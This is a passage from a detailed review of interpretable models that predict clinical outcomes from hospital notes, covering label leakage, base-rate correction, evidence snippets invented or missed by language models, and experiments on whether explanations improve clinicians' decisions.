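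The rule also does not catch faults that have the expected sign, so it would have accepted "brain bleed". Rejecting one question may also leave part of a misleading pattern in related questions, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. Because a language model supplies the expected signs, the rule could remove a surprising but genuine finding before any clinician sees it. A team could avoid this by listing every rejected question and its coefficient on the review screen and checking the notes for each one.

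### How fair are the comparisons?

For head injury, the main comparison was with the PECARN rule, which emergency doctors already use to decide which children can safely go without a scan. HACHI's final AUROC was 0.91, and PECARN's was 0.75. A model using a list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature for clinicians, reached 0.85.

PECARN is meant to miss almost no serious injuries, so AUROC is not a good measure of it. Feng and colleagues therefore also compared the models' specificity, the share of uninjured children correctly left unflagged, at a sensitivity of about 0.90, where a model flags about 90% of injured children.

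| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| OpenEvidence questions | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| PECARN | 0.94 | 0.56 |

In the preprint, HACHI's specificity at this sensitivity rose from 0.48 in the first round to 0.81 in the last, a much larger change than in the AUROC. But the confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 0.91 for the first round and 0.55 to 0.88 for the last.

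A sensitivity of 0.91 is also far below what PECARN achieves in practice. According to NICHD's *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a study at six hospitals applied the rule to 19,999 children with head injuries. The rule identified all 42 important brain injuries in children under two and 168 of the 170 in older children. UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024) adds that neither of the two missed children needed surgery. The rule still classified about 45% of the children as low-risk. Doctors assessed each child before scan results were available, which prevents the kind of leakage that affected HACHI's first round. The Oakland campus was one of the six sites.

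A rule with a sensitivity of 0.91 would have missed about 20 of those 212 injuries. Some of HACHI's misses might be harmless, because it predicts recorded diagnoses of brain injury, while PECARN is meant to detect clinically important ones. But a doctor who wants to rule out injury needs to know HACHI's specificity at a sensitivity near 99%, which can't be determined from a comparison at 90%.

The kidney comparison has a similar weakness. The established Kheterpal index had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66 in the original period, but *Development and validation of an acute kidney injury risk index* (2009) defined kidney injury as a creatinine rise of at least 2 mg/dL or kidney failure within 30 days, which is much more severe than most of the injuries HACHI was used to predict. The 30 questions from OpenEvidence are a fairer comparison. Their AUROC was 0.70 in the original period and 0.67 in the later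 one, compared with 0.76 for HACHI's ten questions in the later period. However, at a sensitivity of 0.92, HACHI's specificity was only 0.31, so it would flag more than two thirds of the patients who did not develop kidney injury.

Feng and colleagues found that more complex models fitted to the questions did no better than logistic regression. But these comparisons do not include a black box trained directly on the notes, so they do not show how much accuracy a hospital loses by reducing a record to five or ten answers.

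### From equal samples to real risks

Both teams sampled equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. This saves work, because the language model has to answer every candidate question for every patient. But it also teaches the model that half of all patients have the outcome. For logistic regression, the distortion falls almost entirely on the constant, and a hospital can correct it by adding the log-odds of the true rate π:

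corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + ln( π / (1 − π) )

Feng and colleagues give the rate of kidney injury after surgery as 2% to 25%. If the rate is 10% at a given hospital, the correction is ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197. A displayed risk of 50% then becomes 10%, and 80% becomes about 31%. The invented patient's unit has a base rate of 20%. Training the three-question edema model on equal samples would raise that patient's displayed risk from 42% to 74%, with the same answers and coefficients.

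In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted which ovarian tumors were malignant, using training data in which 19% were. Balancing the training data made the predictions too high by 1.32 to 1.50 on the log-odds scale, close to the 1.44 expected from the formula. The AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several types of model. Balancing did not improve the AUROC and generally made calibration worse.

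The constant does not affect the AUROC, or the sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen to fit the model's scores, so HACHI's main results would be the same with or without the correction. But a clinician needs the correction to compare a patient's risk with a treatment threshold. A hospital can estimate the constant from a sample of its own patients with the usual mix of outcomes, keeping the coefficients fixed.

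HACHI's models also have an advantage over most note-based models because clinicians can answer the questions themselves, without running a language model. But in the training data, "no" to loss of consciousness could mean either that the child stayed awake or that nobody wrote anything about it. At the bedside, "no" means that the child stayed awake, so coefficients fitted to the training data may not suit clinicians' answers. Only a test with clinicians answering the questions about new patients would show how much this matters. UCSF plans to test HACHI's models in clinical settings but has not reported any results.

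## An additive model that scores each piece of text evidence

Design D keeps the wording of the notes, which is lost in yes-or-no answers. One language model collects short pieces of evidence from the notes, a second gives each piece its own score, and the average score moves the patient's risk up or down from the base rate.

McInerney and colleagues built such a model in 2024 for cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema. They chose these conditions because cancer, infections and vascular disease account for about three quarters of the harm from misdiagnosis, and in intensive care the last two mostly appear as pneumonia and pulmonary edema.

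### Collecting the evidence

The system searches the notes with a list of queries. These are the three conditions and 21 risk factors that a clinician proposed, such as a low ejection fraction, a fever or a history of smoking. For each note and query, Flan-T5-XXL, the language model that CHiLL also used, gets up to two prompts:

1. The first asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the patient at risk of pulmonary edema?" If the answer is no, the note yields nothing for that query.
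2. If the answer is yes, the second asks for the evidence. The reply becomes a snippet, which may copy the note or put it in new words.

For the three conditions, the system asks separately about risk and about signs that the patient already has the condition.

Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* to help radiologists find relevant history. They split it into two steps because a single prompt produced too many false alarms. They tested the single prompt, which requested an answer and an explanation together, on 40 notes by asking about conditions that the patients did not have. Flan-T5 correctly answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes, and Mistral-Instruct, another open model, for 27.9%. One explanation from Mistral-Instruct was that Tylenol, a cool bath, ice packs and a fan might increase the risk of air inside the skull.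 With separate prompts, both models answered "no" for all 40 notes.

Three radiologists then rated snippets from two Boston hospitals. They found 41.5% of Flan-T5's snippets useful at one hospital and 48.4% at the other, compared with 34.4% and 39.7% for sentences from a simple similarity search.

### Scoring and ranking the snippets

The system adds to each snippet the query that produced it and the day of the note. ClinicalBERT then converts each snippet e_j into a vector f(e_j) without access to the other snippets. For condition i, the snippet's score is

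s_ij = w_i · f(e_j)

where w_i is a list of coefficients for that condition. The model averages the scores and adds the result to the base rate:

log-odds_i = b_i + (s_i1 + s_i2 + ... + s_iE) / E

Here E is the number of snippets. McInerney and colleagues set b_i to the log-odds of the condition's base rate rather than fitting it to the data. A hospital with a different base rate can therefore change b_i without changing the scores.

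Each snippet gets a score for all three conditions, whichever query produced it. A passage that points to pneumonia can therefore count against edema.

A long record may yield too many snippets to read, so the system ranks them by their mean squared score:

rank value of snippet j = (s_1j² + s_2j² + s_3j²) / 3

Squaring removes the sign, so strong evidence against a condition also ranks high. It favors a snippet with a large effect on one condition over a snippet with small effects on several. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give a rank value of 3, while three scores of 1.5 give 2.25.

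### The invented patient and a misleading display

Suppose the system retrieves all three findings about the invented patient, and their scores for pulmonary edema are 3.0, 1.2 and −1.2.

| Snippet | Score | Contribution (score ÷ 3) | Risk shown beside the snippet | Patient's risk without the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction | 3.0 | +1.0 | 83% | 20% |
| Fast atrial fibrillation | 1.2 | +0.4 | 45% | 38% |
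| The lungs are clear | −1.2 | −0.4 | 7% | 67% |

The average score is 1.0. Adding it to the base rate's log-odds of −1.386 gives −0.386, or a risk of 40%.

The fourth column shows what a clinician would see in McInerney and colleagues' interface, which is the risk the model would give if the record contained only that snippet. For the low ejection fraction, this is 1.614 on the log-odds scale, or 83%. The contributions of the other two findings cancel out, but a clinician who sees 83% beside the strongest finding and 40% for the patient might conclude that the other two are reassuring overall. The two percentages differ because the display does not divide the snippet's score by the number of snippets.

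The problem gets worse in longer records. If 49 of 50 snippets have a score of zero, the last one needs a score of 50 to add 1 to the log-odds, and the display would show a risk of nearly 100% beside it. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the scores looked inflated and asked their annotators to judge mainly whether each one pointed in the right direction. They suspected that strong snippets have to make up for the many that add nothing, or that the ranking picks out extreme scores. Dividing each displayed score by E would show the snippet's actual contribution.

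### Averaging or summing

Additive models usually sum their contributions, as the pneumonia model did with its curves. McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varies so much between patients. The table shows how each rule's result changes when the invented patient's record gains more snippets.

| Added to the three snippets | Risk with an average | Risk with a sum |
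|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 83% |
| A neutral snippet (score 0) | 35% | 83% |
| A mild risk factor (score 0.5) | 37% | 89% |
| A second copy of the low ejection fraction | 53% | 99% |
| A second copy of all three snippets | 40% | 99% |

Both columns use the same scores. A model trained to sum its scores would learn smaller ones, so the useful comparison is between rows within each column.

When a model averages the evidence, a neutral snippet lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 35%, even though it is unrelated to edema. Even a mild risk factor lowers the prediction, as it did with the weighted average in design B. One alarming finding can therefore have little effect in a long chart, and the sickest patients tend to have the longest charts.

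A sum handles neutral snippets and mild risk factors correctly but counts every copy as new evidence. This is a serious problem in hospital records, where doctors often copy old text into new notes. *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a cancer record in which six follow-up notes repeat the same diagnosis, and argues that a retrieval system should not treat repetition as new evidence. Copying the whole record does not change an average, but copying only one finding does. Merging duplicates before scoring would help with either rule. McInerney and colleagues did not do this, and about one in nine of the snippets their annotators saw nearly duplicated another.

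### Labels from later notes

To train the model, McInerney and colleagues needed to know which patients later received each diagnosis and, to prevent leakage, when it became certain. Diagnosis codes do not show this, so they used Flan-T5 to extract diagnoses from the notes. They split each record at a random point, then took the evidence from the earlier notes and the labels from the later ones.

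Three prompts process each later note. The first checks whether the note contains a confident diagnosis, the second identifies the diagnosis, and the third turns the reply into a list of terms. A program then matches the terms to the three conditions.

The third prompt originally did not offer "none" as an answer, and Flan-T5 sometimes listed pneumonia even when its previous reply had ruled it out, so the team corrected the prompt. They also removed the admitting diagnosis from the notes, because it is often wrong and Flan-T5 seemed to answer as if it were true.

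Clinicians judged about 80% or more of the extracted diagnoses to be correct for each condition. They checked only diagnoses that Flan-T5 had found, so their review didn't measure how many it missed. Each missed diagnosis mislabels a patient with the condition as not having it in the training data. The method also assumes that the doctors' eventual diagnosis was right. A model trained this way can learn to predict diagnoses that doctors made late, but not those they never made.

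### How much accuracy the design loses

McInerney and colleagues compared the additive model with two black boxes. Each model used either the notes or only the retrieved snippets. When given the notes, the additive model scored individual sentences. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and recall is the same as sensitivity. All figures are averages over the three conditions.

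| Model | Input | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | Notes | 0.756 | 0.656 | 0.168 | 0.268 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Notes | 0.796 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.379 |
| Additive model | Notes | 0.795 | 0.565 | 0.205 | 0.301 |
| ClinicalBERT | Snippets | 0.740 | 0.516 | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Additive model | Snippets | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.150 | 0.234 |

The paper concludes that the additive design does not reduce predictive quality. The AUROCs support this, but recall and F1 do not. The additive model's AUROC is within 0.001 of the best black box's on the notes and within 0.007 on the snippets. But of every 100 patients with a condition, the additive model flags about eight fewer than the best black box with the same input, and on snippets it misses 85.

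The choice of threshold may partly explain the lower recall. Averaging many neutral snippets keeps most predictions close to the base rate, so few patients reach a fixed threshold. A lower threshold might catch the patients the model misses while adding few false positives, because the model ranks patients almost as well as the black boxes do. McInerney and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds.

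The comparison on the notes may also favor the additive model, because Clinical-Longformer can process only a limited amount of text at once, while the additive model can score sentences one by one and so cover far more. A black box that could process the whole record might do better.

Retrieval lowers AUROC more than the additive design does. Replacing the sentences with Flan-T5's snippets lowers the additive model's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.733. Clinicians therefore get short, readable evidence only from the snippet version, which does not match the black box.

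A clinician also cannot expect a few snippets to account for the prediction. When McInerney and colleagues limited the number of snippets per patient, performance began to fall once the model had fewer than 20, but their annotators saw at most ten.

### Scoring whole sections

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (Karthikeyan, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) presents a more recent additive model, CALM, that avoids the problem with the number of snippets. Each note is split into fixed sections, such as medical history and physical examination. CALM scores each section separately with a fine-tuned language model, then averages the scores. Every patient has the same number of sections, so averaging differs from summing only in scale.

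They tested CALM on two sets of MIMIC notes, using 8 note sections to predict death in hospital and 22 to predict death within 30 days of discharge. In a third test, they replaced the sections with written answers to 50 questions, using the method from *ClinStructor*.

CALM's AUROC was between 0.029 lower and 0.005 higher than that of black boxes that used the same language models. With the largest model, Qwen3-8B, CALM's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.862, and the black box's was 0.874. The gap was wider in the area under the precision-recall curve, where CALM scored 0.496 and the black box 0.532. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall and is more sensitive to errors when the outcome is rare.

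Part of the loss may come from interactions, which neither CALM nor the model of McInerney and colleagues can express. The invented patient's two heart findings, for example, may be more dangerous together than their separate scores suggest. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore tried a version with a term for each pair of sections:

log-odds = (1 − β) × (average section score) + β × (average pair score)

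The weight β sets how much the pairs count. With Qwen3-8B, plain CALM scored 0.496 on the precision-recall measure, and four settings of this version scored between 0.482 and 0.504. Training CALM to imitate the black box's probabilities as well as the recorded outcomes worked better. It raised CALM's score to as much as 0.517 and kept the additive structure intact.

CALM's sections come straight from the notes, so they contain no invented evidence. But a clinician gets only a single score for a long passage. If all three findings about the hypothetical patient were in the section on the present illness, the clinician could not see that one of them lowered the risk.

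### Why a snippet gets its score

The calculation shows how much each snippet counts but not why, because each score comes from a black-box language model and can depend on details with no medical meaning. Karthikeyan and colleagues found that CALM gave different risks for "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which both mean the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. The allergies section was among the most influential in predicting death in hospital, which may reflect how staff fill in that section more than the allergies themselves.

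In McInerney and colleagues' model, the score also depends on the query and the day, because ClinicalBERT takes both as input with the snippet. The same sentence can therefore get different scores if different queries retrieve it. A snippet is labeled "pulmonary edema" only if Flan-T5 output "yes" to a question about edema, so part of the score may reflect that output rather than the finding in the snippet.

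Sometimes a snippet includes the language model's own prediction. One snippet from the study describes atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate on a heart tracing, then adds that the patient is at risk of pulmonary edema. If the added sentence accounts for most of the score, the additive model is presenting Flan-T5's prediction as evidence. This problem resembles the concept leakage in design C. Scoring the snippet again without the sentence about pulmonary edema would show how much that sentence contributes.

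### What four clinicians made of the snippets

McInerney and colleagues ran a small study to test whether the evidence was useful, with four of their clinical co-authors as annotators and 24 patients. An annotator first reviewed the patient's notes, which took almost three minutes on average, and rated each condition as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. If the notes already stated a diagnosis, the annotator skipped the patient. The annotator then saw the model's predictions, followed by the snippets one at a time, rated how useful each snippet was, and noted whether they had changed their mind.

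The study compared the full method with two reduced versions. One ranked the same kind of snippets by Flan-T5's confidence in the text it generated. The other ranked the last 1,000 sentences of the record by their scores, without using Flan-T5 for retrieval. The table shows the percentage of snippets or sentences that each annotator rated useful or very useful.

| Annotator | Snippets ranked by confidence | Sentences ranked by score | Snippets ranked by score (full method) |
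|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 35.3% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.0% | 41.7% |
| Average | 24.2% | 25.6% | 37.8% |

The full method did best for three of the four annotators. The averages give each annotator equal weight, although annotator 2 rated only five or six items from each reduced version. When all ratings are pooled, the annotators found 20 of 53 items useful with the full method, 13 of 56 with ranked sentences and 10 of 55 with ranking by confidence. The full method's advantage over ranking by confidence is probably real, but its advantage over ranked sentences could be due to chance.

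Even with the full method, more than 60% of the snippets were not useful. The annotators had missed some of the useful ones in their first review, and McInerney and colleagues had hoped the method would find such evidence.

The evidence changed an annotator's mind in seven cases. In two of them, the annotator raised the likelihood of a condition that doctors later recorded. The snippet about atrial fibrillation moved pulmonary edema from unlikely to somewhat likely, and a snippet describing consolidation in the right lung did the same for pneumonia. Both snippets came from the version that ranked them by confidence, so no snippet from the full method led to such a change in this study.

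In most of the other five changes, annotators raised their estimates for conditions that the labels did not include. McInerney and colleagues think this suggests the system may help clinicians catch more cases but also lead to more false alarms. However, some of the five changes may not have been mistakes. In one case, the annotator raised cancer to very likely after seeing that the patient had a history of CLL, a type of leukemia. The missing label may reflect the labeling method more than the annotator's judgment.

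The study had no group that reviewed the notes for longer without the model, so it cannot show that the snippets improved diagnosis. It also left out design B because each annotation took too much time, so the claim that design D is more faithful than B is based on how the models work, not on an experiment.

### Invented evidence

Because Flan-T5 can paraphrase evidence instead of copying it, it can also make evidence up. Of the 108 snippets in the study, 42 were not direct copies. A clinician compared those 42 with the notes and found that five were wholly or partly made up.

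Four of the five came from the full method, and annotators had rated three of those four as useful, so three of the method's 20 useful snippets contained invented evidence. In response to the query about a low ejection fraction, one stated that the patient had a history of heart failure, but the note mentioned only bypass surgery. Another reported a bleeding lesion in the colon that the patient no longer had.

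A false statement of this kind can get a high score because it is short and medically relevant. The additive calculation will then show exactly how much it raised the predicted risk. If Flan-T5 had made up the hypothetical patient's low ejection fraction, the model would give a risk of 40% instead of 20%, and the arithmetic would still look correct.

Ahsan and colleagues found invented evidence in 9.4% of Flan-T5's snippets and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's. The models were less confident when they invented evidence, and their confidence separated real from invented snippets with an AUROC above 0.9. A hospital could therefore discard low-confidence snippets and rank the rest by score, which would combine two of the versions that McInerney and colleagues tested separately.

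Newer models produce fewer made-up facts, although the figures are hard to compare because studies count errors differently. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about the records of 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. In a sample of 50 answers, the records supported 99.2% of the stated facts.

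Summaries in everyday use contain more errors. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, analyzed 719 summaries that Stanford staff had requested through a chat tool. An automated check found an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half the summaries had no more than one such error. Typical mistakes in an earlier sample concerned the order of events, numerical values and who had done what. A mistake in the order of events could lead a clinician to believe that a clear X-ray from last month was taken yesterday.

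Smaller models can still hallucinate often. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23 to 25% in summaries of reports on clot removal after a stroke. In many of these errors, the model named the wrong side of the brain or the wrong blood vessel. The rates for the largest models may therefore not apply to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy.

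Requiring exact quotations would prevent invented text. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which a program accepts a citation only if it matches a passage in the patient's record word for word. But an exact quotation does not guarantee that the claim beside it is true. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang (2026) tested language models on questions about clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

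Design D could use the copied passage itself as the snippet, which would leave no separate claim for the passage to support. But the snippets would be harder to read. The radiologists in Ahsan and colleagues' study preferred the rewritten evidence because copied passages often mixed useful findings with irrelevant text.

### Evidence that never reaches the model

A clinician can check a suspicious snippet against the note, but when the system misses evidence, there is no snippet to check. To estimate how often the first prompt misses evidence, Ahsan and colleagues had radiologists mark 200 notes that contained evidence for a later diagnosis. Flan-T5 answered "yes" for 70.0% of them and Mistral-Instruct for 58.2%. The simple similarity search found 80.4%, although fewer of the sentences it returned were useful. Another note may repeat a finding from a missed note. However, the system can take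 only one snippet from each note for each query, so it can also lose findings from the notes it identifies.

Omission remains the main weakness of newer models. In the study by Cahoon and colleagues, the answers contained 28% to 78% of the facts in the reference answers, depending on the model and how it searched the record. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.7 when it was given as many recent notes as it could process. These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Cahoon and colleagues also found that using a single reference answer underestimates the models. Doctors in a trial of AI-written discharge summaries also reported omissions most often. In their feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

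In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that omissions are also harder to guard against than false statements. A clinician can check a false statement by following a link to its source, but can find an omission only by reviewing the full record, which the system is meant to spare them. All eight clinicians in an ongoing interview study had raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

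The prompts in design D ask only for evidence that a patient has a condition or is at risk of it, so the system is especially likely to omit evidence against a condition. For the invented patient, Flan-T5 should answer "no" when given the X-ray report and the question "Does the patient have pulmonary edema?" The system would then produce no snippet about clear lungs, and the predicted risk would be 67% instead of 40%. Negative scores would still occur, mainly when evidence for one condition counts against another.

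Ahsan and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a patient with suspected demyelination, a loss of the insulation around nerve fibers. A radiologist preferred the simple similarity search to both language models. The search had returned passages from a pathology report showing that the patient probably had a brain tumor instead. Queries about reassuring findings, such as clear lungs or a normal ejection fraction, might help the system find such evidence, but McInerney and colleagues used only queries about conditions, symptoms and risk factors.

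## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians

The study of text evidence with four annotators had no comparison group. Other researchers have run controlled comparisons, mostly with explanations of black-box models. An explanation can improve decisions by making clinicians more likely to follow correct advice or more likely to reject wrong advice. If it only makes them more likely to follow any advice, they will do better when the model is right and worse when it is wrong.

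Many studies instead ask clinicians how much they trust the model or like the explanation. The answers matter to a hospital that wants its staff to use a model, but they don't show whether patients get better diagnoses or treatment.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

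Skepticism about AI may do little to protect physicians from its errors. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Their attitude to AI and their view of the system's reliability made no difference.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations reduce this problem. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read written cases of acute respiratory failure, viewed the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The first two cases came without AI. In the next six, clinicians saw a model's predictions, and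 a randomly chosen half of them also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six cases, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

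| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made no difference. Even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians about 4 points worse off than without AI.

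Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's explanations highlighted only areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

This result counts against the argument that clinicians can use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. Cinà and colleagues limit that argument to inputs with clear meanings, such as glucose, and a highlighted patch of an X-ray has no clear meaning. But clinicians in this experiment only had to notice that the patch was in the wrong place, not know what the model had seen in it. The participants were young (median age 34) and answered an online survey. Radiologists might have made better use of the highlights.

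### What an explanation adds to a good prediction

When a model is mostly accurate, its prediction seems to provide most of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The further gain from the highlighted image was not statistically significant.

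*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists who saw explanatory heatmaps were more accurate overall than those who saw only the model's output, but they overruled the model less often when it was wrong. Whether a hospital gains from such a display depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are.

A study that includes only correct advice cannot detect this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in its cases was correct. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree with the system more often will improve their accuracy, including a persuasive but false explanation.

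### Trust and influence

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, measured trust and influence separately. They asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients from paper records, within four hours. After each estimate, the physician received a survival probability from one of two supposed AI systems and could revise the estimate. One system showed the factors behind its advice and the other did not. Influence was measured as

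weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A physician who starts at 60%, receives advice of 30% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 10/30, or 0.33. A weight of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they fully accepted it.

The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In 30% of cases, the physicians did not change their answers. In the rest, they typically moved their answers about halfway toward the advice.

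The median shift was only 4 percentage points, but that can matter for a borderline patient. The physicians also decided who should go to intensive care and who should receive palliative care, and each additional percentage point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of intensive care by 1.16. If that relationship holds for changes caused by the advice, a 4-point increase would raise a patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

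Months later, Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the explained system a median of 7 out of 10 and the unexplained one 4. Both systems had shown the same predefined probabilities, and the researchers had generated the values in the explanations at random. Physicians therefore remembered the explained system as more trustworthy because of meaningless explanations, although its advice had not influenced them more.

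The random values also limit the experiment. Some physicians questioned the factors displayed, which may have canceled out any persuasive effect of having an explanation. A genuine explanation might have changed their estimates more. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the advice helped.

Explanations had more influence in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, which compared a result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Among senior physicians, the mean weight on advice rose from 0.34 to 0.57 with the chart and to 0.73 with the chart and interpretation. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then to 0.73. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and ease of use also increased.

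Such an increase is good only if the advice is good. Suppose a doctor puts the invented patient's risk of pulmonary edema at 40%, and a faulty model gives 10%. With a weight of 0.34, the doctor would lower the estimate to 30%. With a weight of 0.73, the weight for the highest-rated display, the estimate would fall further, to 18%, which is below the unit's base rate.

### Which explanations clinicians like

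Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three ways of explaining a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The 39 nurses and physicians saw all three for each of five synthetic patients:

- An attribution scored each measurement, using integrated gradients.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to fall out of the highest-risk group, such as a lower heart rate.
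- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group.

Participants rated their agreement that each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for helping participants understand the model. Most participants wanted only the few most important factors, but nearly half wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

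Brown and colleagues also asked participants, before they saw any explanation, to rank the five measurements that they thought best showed the patient's risk. Participants could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed 0.81 positions after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. So explanations did affect what clinicians considered important, but the researchers did not check whether the new rankings were better. All five patients were at high risk and the model predicted this each time, so participants had no wrong prediction to reject.

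The 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals interviewed by Haas and colleagues also preferred SHAP, mainly for its chart, and found rules too superficial. But preferences may depend more on presentation than content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported more trust in another explanation method than in SHAP. Much of that difference seemed to come from the participants' preference for text over charts, and it disappeared when the researchers compared explanations in the same format.

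### An interpretable model that clinicians rated lowest

Few experiments include an inherently interpretable model. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) included one as part of ALFABETO, an Italian project to predict whether a patient with Covid-19 needs a hospital bed or can recover at home. The interpretable model was a Bayesian network, which uses a diagram of linked probabilities to show how factors depend on each other. The black box was a gradient boosting model, explained post hoc with SHAP and AraucanaXAI. AraucanaXAI fits a small decision tree around the patient's case and turns the tree into if-then rules.

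Ten clinicians from one hospital each assessed ten real patients and rated how understandable and useful each explanation was. They rated the Bayesian network lowest on both. SHAP was the favorite overall. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their assessments and emergency doctors in 44%. The emergency doctors chose AraucanaXAI in another 36%, and one of them said its rules resembled the flowcharts in an emergency doctor's head. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on the network, which they often skipped.

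A model can therefore be interpretable by design and still be hard for clinicians to read, as Sokol and Vogt argue. The result is weaker evidence about additive models or point scores, because a network of conditional probabilities is much harder to follow than a short sum. Bergomi and colleagues also suspect that their training video did not explain the network well enough.

How often the clinicians agreed with the predictions is more worrying than their ratings. Half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions on average. In 100 assessments, at most 50 of the about 86 agreements could have been with correct predictions, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

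"Wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and the interviews suggest that many of these cases were borderline. The order may also have encouraged agreement, because each clinician saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, much as in the mammography experiment. The study cannot show whether any of the three explanations made wrong predictions more convincing, because clinicians stated their agreement only after seeing all three and there was no comparison group without explanations.

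### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best evidence that explanations help clinicians comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans, and wrote each diagnosis in free text with no upper time limit. One group had no support. The other three received GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

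The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist gave GPT-4's diagnosis or the first one on its list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

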